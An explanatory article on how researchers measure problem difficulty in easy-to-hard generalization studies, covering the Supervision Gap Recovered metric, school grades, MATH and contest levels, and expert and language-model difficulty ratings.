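# How problem difficulty is measured in studies of easy-to-hard generalization

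## What easy-to-hard studies test and why they need a measure of difficulty

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well an AI model performs on hard problems when its training or prompt contained only easy ones. People steer language models with labels, which are answers or judgements that somebody has marked as correct. AI safety researchers study easy-to-hard generalization because good labels become scarce as problems get harder. Almost any adult can mark school arithmetic, but a graduate-level physics question needs a physicist, who costs money and may still get it wrong. Researchers call the problem of supervising a model whose outputs people struggle to judge *scalable oversight*. One proposed approach is to train the model on problems people can label and hope that it does well on the rest.

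Labels on hard problems are less accurate. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts are about 90% accurate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, and at most 72% accurate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even problems that specialists write and check for publication contain errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the page for a benchmark of several hundred advanced mathematics problems, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes similar corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.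 Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, so some of their apparent failures were presumably errors in the answer key.

Labeling errors also weaken the case for training on hard problems. In one simulation on MMLU questions, Hase and colleagues gave the hard training data twice the labeling error rate of the easy data. Once the easy data's error rate reached 10%, training on it produced better results on hard questions than training on the hard data.

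### The standard design

An experimenter cannot score a model on problems whose answers nobody knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) say of their own tests that there is no ground truth (reference answers treated as correct) for measuring progress where human experts actually struggle. Easy-to-hard studies therefore simulate this situation. The experimenters choose hard problems whose answers they have, withhold those answers from the easy-trained model, and use them at the end to score it.

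Take the MMLU experiment of Hase and colleagues. They collected 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science, and called the high-school questions easy and the college questions hard. One pretrained model, Meta's Llama-2-70b, then sat the college questions under three conditions:

- easy-trained: the model has received high-school questions with their answers;
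- hard-trained: it has received the same number of college questions with their answers;
- zero-shot: it has received no training examples for the task, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning.

The hard-trained condition is the ceiling, because it shows what a developer could achieve with good labels for hard problems, which the real situation lacks. The zero-shot condition is the floor, since a model trained on much of the internet can answer many college questions without help.

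"Training" covers several procedures here. With in-context examples, the experimenter puts solved questions in the prompt before the test question, and the model's weights don't change. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten such examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, or a small set of added ones, so that the model gives the labelled answers more often. A linear probe is a simple classifier that the experimenter fits to the model's internal activations. Hase and colleagues call all of these "finetuning", even in-context examples, which matters when comparing their results with those of other studies. For the probes and the weight updates they used only 160 training questions, because a larger hard training set would have left too few of the 603 college questions for testing.

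Every condition should be tested only on hard items, because an average over all difficulty levels can make a failure on the hard ones look like a success. In a chess experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on puzzles that human players find easy and tested them on puzzles of every level. The fine-tuned models beat the zero-shot models on the whole test set, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well or slightly worse.

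In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues study weak-to-strong generalization, a related problem that is easily confused with easy-to-hard generalization. A small model labels problems of every difficulty, making some mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. Easy-to-hard studies instead assume that supervision is reliable but available only for the easier problems.

Both designs are simulations, and a simulation can make a method look better than it is. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual datasets are tidier than real work: they contain similar numbers of right and wrong examples, every item has a definite answer, and no other feature of the text stands out to the model more than truth does. The researchers built datasets without these properties, and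 none of the techniques they tried, including easy-to-hard training, performed reliably well.

### Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues summarise the three conditions in one number, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy-trained accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (hard-trained accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)

All three accuracies are measured on hard test items. Suppose the zero-shot model gets 50% of them right, the easy-trained model 64% and the hard-trained model 66%. Training on hard labels then adds 16 points to zero-shot accuracy and training on easy labels adds 14, so SGR is 14/16, or 87.5%. An SGR of 100% means that easy labels did as well as hard ones, and 0% means that they did no better than no labels. SGR does not measure absolute performance, and the easy-trained model in this example still gets 36% of the hard items wrong.

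SGR depends on the zero-shot accuracy it uses as a floor. If a better-worded prompt lifts the zero-shot model from 50% to 60%, SGR drops from 87.5% to 67%, although the easy-trained and hard-trained models have not changed. A poor zero-shot prompt therefore makes easy training look more effective. The examples might also teach only the answer format. Hase and colleagues tested this with prompts made up of trivial questions in the right format, such as what people use to wash dishes. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples in the prompt, so format alone cannot explain the results.

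The denominator causes more trouble because it can be small. If the three accuracies are 50%, 51% and 52%, SGR is 50%. One more percentage point for the easy-trained model, which is about six questions on a 603-question test set, raises SGR to 100%.

Estimates by Hase and colleagues show this problem in practice. For grade-school science questions sorted by grade, they estimate an SGR of 0.96 with a 95% interval of ± 0.10, which is informative. For MMLU the estimate is 0.97 ± 0.59. For StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, it is 0.72 ± 0.93, which is consistent both with easy training being useless and with it clearly beating hard training. On MMLU and StrategyQA the test for a difference from zero gave p = 0.079, above the customary 0.05 threshold, though the paper's main text calls the results statistically significant.

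Mallen and colleagues report an extreme case with performance gap recovered (PGR), which has the same form as SGR but a different floor. In their study, the floor is a probe trained on deliberately false labels. On one of their datasets, about who wrote which book, the floor and ceiling agreed to two decimal places, and PGR ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the probing method. The team flags these values as noise.

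A paper on a different subject, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), sets a sensible rule of computing an interval for the denominator first and reporting the ratio only if that interval excludes zero, with the denominator beside it. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the three lower levels of MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels, and some of these models beat models trained on all five. A "gap recovered" makes little sense when the result is above the supposed ceiling, so they report plain accuracies instead of the ratio.

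### What difficulty does in the study

Easy-to-hard studies need a measure of difficulty, most basically, to separate easy items from hard ones, and researchers choose the cutoffs. Sun and colleagues split MATH between levels 3 and 4. Hase and colleagues count a school mathematics problem as easy if its solution takes two or three steps and hard if it takes six or more, and they leave out the problems in between. Mallen and colleagues use the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. The gap between easy and hard items can therefore differ widely among studies described as "easy-to-hard".

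The measure also has to identify test items that can stand in for problems people cannot label reliably. A study can only use test items that someone has labeled, so calling them hard means claiming that they resemble the problems nobody could label, at least in the respects that affect the model. Some measures support that claim poorly. In the addition dataset of Mallen and colleagues, difficulty is the size of the smaller number, but the largest numbers have only four digits, so anyone can check even the hardest sums by hand.

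People also use measures of difficulty to extrapolate results to harder problems. The widest jump in the study by Hase and colleagues is from third-grade to college science, and it matters because of what it might indicate about problems harder than those. Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where almost no amount of human effort yields accurate labels, as with unsolved scientific questions. How far one can extrapolate depends on what the difficulty measure captures. If it is question length, extending the trend gives predictions about longer questions, and there is no particular reason to expect those to be unsolved ones.

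So what does it mean for a problem to be hard? Hase and colleagues list five possibilities:

- solving it takes specialised training or knowledge;
- people need longer to solve it;
- people are less sure of the answer they reach;
- people with similar expertise disagree about the answer, while accepting that there is an objective one;
- experts have a dependable method for finding the answer, but the method is expensive or noisy, as a laboratory experiment can be.

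The time a task takes is different from the expertise it requires. Adding up a year of shop receipts takes an afternoon and no expertise, while a radiologist may need only seconds to read a scan that a layperson could not read in a week. The distinction matters for oversight because more money can pay for more hours of work but may not settle a disagreement among the best available experts.

Hase and colleagues tried to capture these properties with seven measures: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and a score based on how badly smaller models predict the answer. This set is broader than most studies use, but none of the measures directly records how long anyone took, how sure they were, or whether experts disagreed. The study therefore measures three of the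 five senses of difficulty only through proxies.

### Where the measures come from

Difficulty is always difficulty for some solver, and a measure's source is the best clue to which solver it concerns.

| Source | What the measure uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human judgements or human performance | School grade, expert rating, solving time, disagreement among annotators |
| The problem's structure | The text or a written solution | Question length, number of reasoning steps, size of the numbers |
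| Models | Model answers, probabilities or learning | Share of attempts solved, loss, description length |

Some methods fit in more than one row. For example, the same statistics estimate difficulty equally well from the successes and failures of students or of language models.

*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) classifies measures by whether they come from people or models and by whether they depend on the task. Sentence length and word rarity are task-agnostic because they are the same whatever question one asks about the sentence, while disagreement among annotators and a model's loss during training depend on the task. The scheme classes sentence length as "human" because it is meant to track how hard people find a text, and Hase and colleagues treat question length the same way. Structure has its own row here because a script can count the words without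 anyone reading the sentence.

The results of Toborek and colleagues support their second distinction, though. They tested their scheme on a dataset of sentence pairs for which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from the other. All the task-agnostic measures together explained less than 5% of the variation in annotator disagreement, and less than 10% of the variation in any measure of how hard the items were for the models to learn. Annotator disagreement did correlate with the models' learning difficulty. The study covers one dataset and three small, old models, and its subject was the order in which to present training examples. Even so, the results are evidence against using sentence length to measure difficulty for either people or models.

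Hase and colleagues compare two measures on the same items using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), as do Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. The correlation ignores the measures' units and depends only on how similarly they order the items. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, if school grade orders four questions A, B, C, D and the number of reasoning steps orders them B, A, D, C, then ρ is 0.6.

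Real measures often agree much less than that. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. But Kordi and colleagues, who ranked items by the results of thousands of language models, found that easy-to-hard generalization was limited and weakened as training and test difficulty grew further apart.

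## School grades and competition levels

The quickest way to measure difficulty is to use labels the problems already have. Schools sort questions by year, and contest organisers put the easy ones first. Many easy-to-hard studies reuse these labels, so their results depend on the labels' original purpose, which was usually to teach children or to rank contestants.

### School grades

ARC is a collection of multiple-choice science questions for American schoolchildren. Hase and colleagues used 4,521 of them, from grade 3 (age eight or nine) to grade 8 (age thirteen or fourteen). They define a question's grade level as the education that would typically enable someone to answer it. They count grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard, and leave out grades 6 and 7 as medium.

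The high-school/college split that Hase and colleagues use for MMLU is coarser. It depends only on the subject a question is filed under, such as high-school physics or college physics, and has no medium group. One college computer science question asks how quickly a machine with unlimited processors could run a short list of assignments such as "A := B + C". A high-school student could probably answer it once someone explained the notation, but it counts as hard because it is filed under a college subject. The high-school and college sets also cover different topics.

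### The levels of the MATH dataset

MATH has 12,500 problems in seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, each with a worked solution and a level from 1 to 5. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) say they set the levels "following AoPS" (Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics). Within each subject, the problems people find easiest are level 1 and those they find hardest are level 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a middle-school contest, are often level 1, while problems from the AIME, a much harder high-school contest, are level 5.

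In January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025) sent a takedown notice for MATH to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. According to the notice, more than 10,000 of the dataset's 12,500 problems closely matched problems in Alcumus, the company's online practice system. Some of these came from contests, but the company's staff had written others, so "competition problems" only partly describes MATH. Alcumus also has the same seven subjects as MATH. Hugging Face had removed the dataset by 16 January, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *MATH* page.

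This matters for the levels because Alcumus estimates difficulty from students' answers. As Art of Problem Solving's *Alcumus* article explains, every student and every problem has a hidden score, and the system predicts:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(problem score − student score))

In Alcumus, a student whose score equals a problem's has a 50% chance of solving it, and the system adjusts both scores as answers come in. If the levels in MATH are bands of these scores, they summarise how real students performed. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention Alcumus when they describe the levels, and they give no rule for turning its scores into five bands. AoPS Wiki's *Alcumus* page lists an award for solving a Level 25 problem, so Alcumus itself has many more than five levels. The levels in MATH may therefore rest on student data, an editor's judgement, or both.

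### Position in a contest paper, and tiers

The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are 25-question multiple-choice exams for American high-school students. High scorers can take the AIME, which has 15 questions and no answer choices. Problems get harder through each exam, so a problem's number serves as a difficulty label. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* converts these positions to a common scale from 1 to 10.

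| Contest | Problem numbers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | 1–10 | 1–1.5 |
| AMC 10 | 11–20 | 1.5–2.5 |
| AMC 10 | 21–25 | 3–4.5 |
| AMC 12 | 1–10 | 1.5–2 |
| AMC 12 | 11–20 | 2.5–3.5 |
| AMC 12 | 21–25 | 3–6 |
| AIME | 1–5 | 3 |
| AIME | 6–9 | 4 |
| AIME | 10–12 | 5 |
| AIME | 13–15 | 6 |

AIME problems range from 3 to 6 on this scale, although Hendrycks and colleagues put them all in level 5. The first AIME problems rate no higher than the last AMC 10 problems.

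The ratings are rough, and according to the wiki, many are not directly comparable because the contests have different rules. The wiki rates problem 10 on a typical AIME at 4 in its general description of the scale but at 5 in its AIME entry. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), which includes a version of the scale in its instructions to a language model that rates problems, puts the first three AIME problems at 2. Researchers still rely on the scale. For example, *Omni-MATH* (2024), an olympiad-level benchmark, takes its difficulty scores from the AoPS ratings page where it can, on the grounds that a contest's overall difficulty and popularity are not enough to rate a problem.

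A problem's position also depends on who takes the exam. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 share about half their questions, and a shared question can appear as many as three places later in the AMC 10, whose contestants are younger. One 2019 question was number 24 on the AMC 10 and number 22 on the AMC 12. In olympiads held over two sessions, the order of difficulty restarts in the second session, so problem 4 is about as hard as problem 1. The online platform LIVE by Po-Shen Loh rates every AMC and AIME problem from people's attempts in *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty*, and these ratings can be used to check how well position reflects difficulty.

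Research mathematics has no curriculum or exam paper that ranks problems by difficulty. Epoch AI divides FrontierMath into four tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest. Its *FrontierMath problems* page instead groups the public examples by quintile of difficulty. According to the page, problems often take expert mathematicians several hours. Quintiles are purely relative, so if Epoch AI added a batch of harder problems, some existing ones would drop into a lower quintile without becoming any easier.

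### A study built on levels

Sun and colleagues built a training method around the difficulty levels of MATH. They treated levels 1 to 3 as problems that people can supervise and levels 4 and 5 as ones they cannot, so the method used questions from all five levels but solutions only from levels 1 to 3. Their base models were the 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

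Their idea was that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a model that learns to judge solutions to easy problems might also judge solutions to hard ones. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on worked solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3.
2. Train an evaluator, also on levels 1 to 3, to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. Some versions also learn to judge the final answer.
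3. Use the evaluator on problems of every level, either to choose among many solutions from the generator (re-ranking) or to reward the generator during reinforcement learning.

One example shows how re-ranking works. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the question asks for the length of a hallway that it crosses in 90 seconds. Among the generator's sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 metres and 99 gave the correct answer, 10 metres, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. Weighted voting instead adds up the evaluator's scores for each answer, and it picks the correct one because 10 metres totalled 23.7 and 36 metres totalled 11.3.

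The headline results were 34.0% for the 7B model after reinforcement learning and 52.5% for the 34B model with re-ranking over 1,024 samples. Both figures are for MATH500, a sample of 500 test problems from all five levels, so neither is an accuracy on hard problems. For the 7B model, Sun and colleagues also report the two groups separately:

| 7B model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
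| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

These percentages amount to 26 more correct answers, 23 on easy problems and 3 on hard ones, so the reinforcement learning result is mostly evidence that the model got better at the kind of problem it had supervision for. Re-ranking provides better evidence of easy-to-hard generalization, because weighted voting beat majority voting by more on the harder problems.

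Training on hard problems also helped little. After fine-tuning only on levels 4 and 5, the 7B model solved 15.3% of the hard test problems, compared with 14.9% after training on levels 1 to 3 and 13.7% after training on all five. These percentages correspond to 40, 39 and 36 correct answers out of roughly 260, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems labeled introductory, interview or competition. They trained a 34B coding model and an evaluator on only the introductory problems. When the evaluator chose among 16 attempts, the share of interview problems solved rose from 6.0% to 10.7%, but the number of competition problems solved rose only from 1 to 3 out of 100.

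Splitting MATH between levels 3 and 4 ensures that the generator and evaluator never learn from solutions to problems rated hard for their subject. It doesn't ensure that people would struggle to label those problems, since people wrote the solutions to all of them. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 random MATH problems each, with an hour and no calculator, the scores ranged from 8 to 18. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 18 and lost points only through arithmetic slips. More than half of MATH is at levels 4 and 5, so some people can clearly label the hard problems.

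The supervision on the easy part was only partly human. In some runs, the evaluator learned from people's judgements of individual steps in solutions written by GPT-4. For the 34.0% model, ChatGPT wrote the solutions and an automatic procedure judged the steps. The study simulates a world in which people can supervise only levels 1 to 3, and the level labels are the only reason to set the limit there.

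These results are from 2024, and the models were small even then. Epoch AI found that by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, publicly available models solved more than 95% of contest problems rated up to 5 on a scale based partly on the AoPS ratings. That range includes most of the AIME, the contest that Hendrycks and colleagues used to illustrate level 5 of MATH. In 2021, the models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH as a whole.

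### Where the labels mislead

Grades and levels are ordinal, so they rank problems without measuring the distances between them. The step from grade 3 to grade 5 need not equal the step from grade 6 to grade 8. An easy/hard split needs only the order, but a claim that performance falls by a certain number of points per grade assumes equal steps. Steps between contest positions can also be uneven. On the AoPS scale, the middle ten problems of the AMC 10 cover one rating point, while the last five cover one and a half. The jump from third-grade to college science in the study by Hase and colleagues also joins two labelling schemes, ARC's and MMLU's. College science is clearly harder, but the two schemes have no common unit for measuring how much harder.

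A grade also reflects when schools teach a topic, and questions on one topic can vary widely in difficulty. Art of Problem Solving gives an example from the Alcumus topic "Using Geometry in Probability". In the easiest problem, students find the chance that a spinner lands on an odd number. The hardest involves three people who arrive at a café at random times and leave under different conditions. Alcumus gives the same hypothetical student a 97% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. A label based on the topic's place in the curriculum would treat the two as equally hard. The order in which schools teach topics matters even less for a language model, because it doesn't learn third-grade material before eighth-grade material. Hase and colleagues also caution that human and model difficulty may not correlate strongly.

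The levels of MATH have the opposite weakness. They separate easy from hard problems within a subject, but they are not comparable across subjects. The problem about the robot in the hallway is level 5, but solving it requires only converting units and multiplying. A level 3 precalculus problem asks for the smallest possible dot product of two vectors with lengths 3 and 4, which is quick for anyone who has studied vectors but meaningless to anyone else. With the cutoff that Sun and colleagues use, the vector problem is easy and the robot problem is hard, even though many twelve-year-olds could label the robot problem but not the vector problem. Splitting each subject separately would at least prevent studies from comparing such pairs, but each subject would then have fewer test items (the whole test set has 1,324 level 5 problems, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* page).

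The top level also stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. The zero-shot, easy-trained and hard-trained models all score close to 100%, so the denominator of SGR shrinks towards zero, and wrong reference answers make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Researchers can move to a harder benchmark, but a "level 5" in one benchmark has no fixed relation to a "Tier 4" in another.

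### Why researchers still use them

School grades and competition levels are already assigned, so researchers don't have to sort the problems themselves. Because the labels are public, other researchers can reproduce a split exactly. The labels also usually predate the model being tested, which means nobody chose them to suit its strengths. They track model performance to some extent. When Sun and colleagues let their models try each problem many times, the models solved almost all level 1 problems but left many level 5 problems unsolved.

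School grades and competition levels are useful for research on oversight mainly because they indicate who could have labelled a question. A developer who knows that a question is at high-school level knows roughly whom to hire to answer it, and could not learn this from statistics about a model's errors. School and college levels are better for this purpose than the levels in MATH, because they refer to an education that a person either has or lacks. A MATH level indicates who could label a problem only when combined with the problem's subject, since level 5 prealgebra and level 5 precalculus require different labellers.

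## Difficulty ratings by experts, annotators and language models

When a dataset comes without grades or levels, researchers can ask a subject expert, a hired annotator or a language model to rate how hard each item is. Any item can be rated, even one that nobody has solved, and a model can produce thousands of ratings cheaply. But a rating is an opinion. For exam questions, researchers can check it against the share of students who answered correctly.

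### How raters score items

The simplest scale rates problems 1 for easy, 2 for medium and 3 for hard. Each rater must decide what counts as hard, and for whom. More elaborate schemes classify items by the kind of thinking they require. Hase and colleagues used this as one of their seven measures, alongside an expert rating. The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, named after the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Depth of Knowledge, by the education researcher Norman Webb, has four: recall, skills and concepts, strategic thinking, and extended thinking.

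| Scheme | Example at the lowest level | Example at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's taxonomy | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Design an experiment to test whether music affects plant growth. |
| Depth of Knowledge | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | Monitor a local stream for a term and explain how its pollution changes. |

Neither scheme measures how many people succeed at an item. Most people would get "In what year did the Great Northern War end?" wrong, although it requires only recall, while most seven-year-olds can write a sentence about a river, which counts as creation. A study that separates easy from hard items by Bloom level therefore tests whether a model generalizes from one kind of thinking to another.

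Epoch AI rates each FrontierMath problem on the mathematical background it requires, from high school to research level, and separately estimates how long an expert would need to find the key idea and then to work out the answer. These separate ratings distinguish problems that need rare knowledge from those that need a long calculation, which a single score would not do.

Other raters predict the solve rate directly. In the Angoff method, which many examination boards use to set a pass mark, panellists imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is the pass mark. The method assumes that experts can make such estimates.

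### How well experts predict what students can do

Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*. They asked four professors at the University of Groningen what percentage of students would answer each of 112 true/false exam questions correctly. The questions came from a bachelor's course in neural networks and a master's course in machine learning. One professor had written the exams and taught the students, and the other three were qualified to teach the courses. All four saw the correct answers, plus one sample question with its actual solve rate. The researchers also gave the task to Gemini 2.5, a Google model. The table gives the rank correlation (ρ) between each rater's estimates and the students' results.

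| Rater | Neural networks (59 questions) | Machine learning (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Professor who wrote the exams | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average of professors 1 to 3 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Three of the four professors could not tell the easier neural network questions from the harder ones at all. Professor 3 did better but skipped 16 of the questions, citing unfamiliar concepts. Averaging the estimates of professors 1 to 3 didn't help. The professors' typical errors ranged from 16 to 36 percentage points, and they shared no tendency to guess too high or too low. Guessing the average solve rate for every question would have given an error of about 17 points in one course and 13 in the other.

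Those last figures roughly equal the spread of the solve rates, so most questions were similar in difficulty and hard to tell apart, partly because a student who guesses on a true/false question is right half the time. Such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The same professors could probably tell a third-grade question from a college one. Even so, Zotos and colleagues cite an earlier study by van de Watering and van der Rijt in which teachers also judged difficulty correctly for only a small proportion of questions.

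Experts misjudge difficulty partly because they no longer notice the steps that stop a beginner, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Seeing the correct answer, as these professors did, may make this worse. Knowing the students should help, and the professor who wrote the exams was the most accurate human rater in the machine learning course. That professor had no such advantage in the neural networks course.

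### Language models as raters

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what students find hard, but they can also answer most of the questions correctly. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10, using eight different wordings of the prompt. They compared the ratings with official difficulty estimates from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that infer an item's difficulty from who answered it correctly.

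Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered the questions best, with a ρ of 0.37. A small version of Llama 3 had the smallest typical error, 1.40 points, but only because it rated most questions near the middle, and its ρ was just 0.10. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller error than any model's, 1.19 points. The models also rated questions as too easy, with underestimates making up 92% of the most extreme errors. The setup may explain some of the failure, because the models read English translations with written descriptions in place of the diagrams. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

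Stronger models can be worse at rating difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test that labels each one easy, medium or hard. The best prompted model on a test set of 217 questions was GPT-4.1, which got 62% of the labels right. GPT-5, a more capable model, got 39%. It didn't label any question hard, and it labelled 37 of the 65 hard questions easy and the other 28 medium. GPT-5.4, a newer model, labelled three of the 65 hard.

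GPT-5 ordered the questions much better than it labeled them. Its ρ was 0.46, close to the 0.50 that GPT-4.1 reached with default settings. Its ratings partly tracked which questions were harder, but its boundaries between the levels were in the wrong places. In an easy-to-hard study, asking a model which items are "hard" could therefore produce an empty hard set, while ranking the items by its ratings and taking the top quarter could still work. Many items would tie with only three labels, so it would be better to ask for a finer score.

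Wang, Jiao and colleagues suggest that the curse of knowledge affects models too, and two of their results fit this explanation. GPT-5's labels were most accurate with its reasoning set to the minimum, and they improved when the prompt told it to respond as a weak student. On a version of the question set without figures, the weak-student prompt raised GPT-5's quadratic weighted kappa from 0.14 to 0.43. This agreement score is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises a two-level error four times as heavily as a one-level error. But the same prompt did little or nothing for many of the other models.

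Adjusting the boundaries cannot fix a model that ranks problems in the wrong order. Of 770 Indonesian undergraduates who took a 32-item arithmetic test, only 34% correctly divided 100 by ½. The common wrong answers were 50 and 100, and many students seem to believe that division always makes a number smaller. Four commercial AI systems rated the difficulty of this question several times on a scale from 1 to 100, and every rating fell between 6 and 18. Over the whole test, the systems ordered the items fairly well, with ρ between 0.52 and 0.70 against IRT difficulty. Their worst errors were on fractions, which schools teach early but students misunderstand for years, so a rating based on when schools teach a topic has the same weakness as grade labels.

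### Asking for something other than a score

Raters may find it easier to say which of two items is harder than to place one item on a scale. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested this on questions from two American medical licensing exams. Comparing every pair would be expensive, since 528 questions make 139,128 pairs. The researchers therefore collected only some of the comparisons and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score such that:

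P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

This has the same form as the Alcumus formula, with a second item in place of the student. Comparisons by openly available models predicted the examinees' results better than the same models' direct ratings did. Xiong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Raina and Gales on 658 reading questions, in which ChatGPT-3.5's ρ rose from 0.18 to 0.40 when it compared questions instead of rating them. However, Gemini 2.5 predicted solve rates less well when Zotos and colleagues showed it the whole question set at once.

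The best combination of signals that Xiong and colleagues found reached a ρ of 0.45 on one exam and 0.49 on the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well with a single direct rating per question (0.44 and 0.49). In a 2024 competition on the first exam, the winning system reached only 0.25, and only 15 of the 43 entries did better than predicting the average for every question. The newest models therefore rank medical questions by difficulty clearly better than the specialised systems of two years earlier, but they are still far from accurate. The exams' writing rules make the task harder because they ban padding, misleading details and needlessly complicated wording, which might otherwise reveal a question's difficulty.

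Another approach is to score the demands an item makes and derive its difficulty from the scores. In one of the prompts that Brant and colleagues tried, the model considered reading complexity, background knowledge, reasoning steps and the quality of the wrong options before giving a number. This prompt produced their best overall ordering, though it was not the best for every model. Wang, Jiao and colleagues describe a study by Yi and colleagues that fed eight such features, including the number of reasoning steps and the complexity of the calculations, into a trained classifier. The classifier assigned 81% of the items to the correct one of three difficulty levels, but the study had only 263 college entrance mathematics questions.

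*Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts how difficult a question is for people from how language models solve it. Two reasoning models worked through each question, and a classifier labelled every sentence of their reasoning as one of eight activities, such as planning, carrying out a step or checking. A second program learned to predict difficulty from the amount of each activity, the switches between activities and the question's text. On 1,075 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, it chose the correct difficulty level out of three 73% of the time. GPT-5, when asked directly, was correct 35% of the time, about what it would have scored by giving nearly every question the same level. But the method needs training questions whose difficulty for students is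 already known, and on medical questions it explained only 12% of the variation in difficulty.

A model can also answer the questions itself in the role of a student, but its own ability interferes with the simulation. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated students predicted real difficulty better when the underlying model was weaker at mathematics. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models, and according to a summary by Xiong and colleagues, the most capable ones could not suppress their own knowledge.

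### What a study should report

With a ρ of 0.45, ratings separate easy items from hard ones imprecisely. If a researcher splits a dataset at the median rating, and both the ratings and the true difficulties are roughly bell-shaped, about 65% of the items land in the half where student results would put them, compared with 50% under random assignment. The easy and hard training sets each contain many items that belong in the other, so the two models learn from similar data. This pushes SGR towards 100% even if easy-to-hard generalization is poor. Using only the easiest and hardest quarters, as Mallen and colleagues do, reduces the problem.

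Readers can judge how much rating errors affect a study's results only if the study reports how many people rated each item, what they knew about the subject, which solvers they had in mind and how closely they agreed. If a model rated the items, the study needs to report the model's name, prompt and settings. In the admission test study, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54% to 62% when the researchers reduced the randomness of its answers.

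Agreement between raters isn't enough, as the uniformly low ratings for 100 ÷ ½ show. A study should also compare its ratings with actual solve rates on at least a fairly large sample of items. With 30 items, the 95% interval around a ρ of 0.4 runs from about 0.05 to 0.67, and with 200 items from about 0.28 to 0.51. Few people could attempt most FrontierMath problems, so the comparison there would have to use the easier ones, and it wouldn't show whether the raters are as accurate about the rest.

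## Counting reasoning steps and instance size

Researchers can also measure difficulty by counting something in the problem or its solution, such as the steps in a worked answer, the digits in a multiplication or the disks in a puzzle. This doesn't require asking or testing anyone. Researchers still have to decide what to count, even though counts look more objective than ratings.

### Steps in a written solution

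Hase and colleagues split GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by the number of steps in human-written solutions. They treat problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. For StrategyQA, they count facts instead, treating questions with one or two facts as easy and those with four or five as hard.

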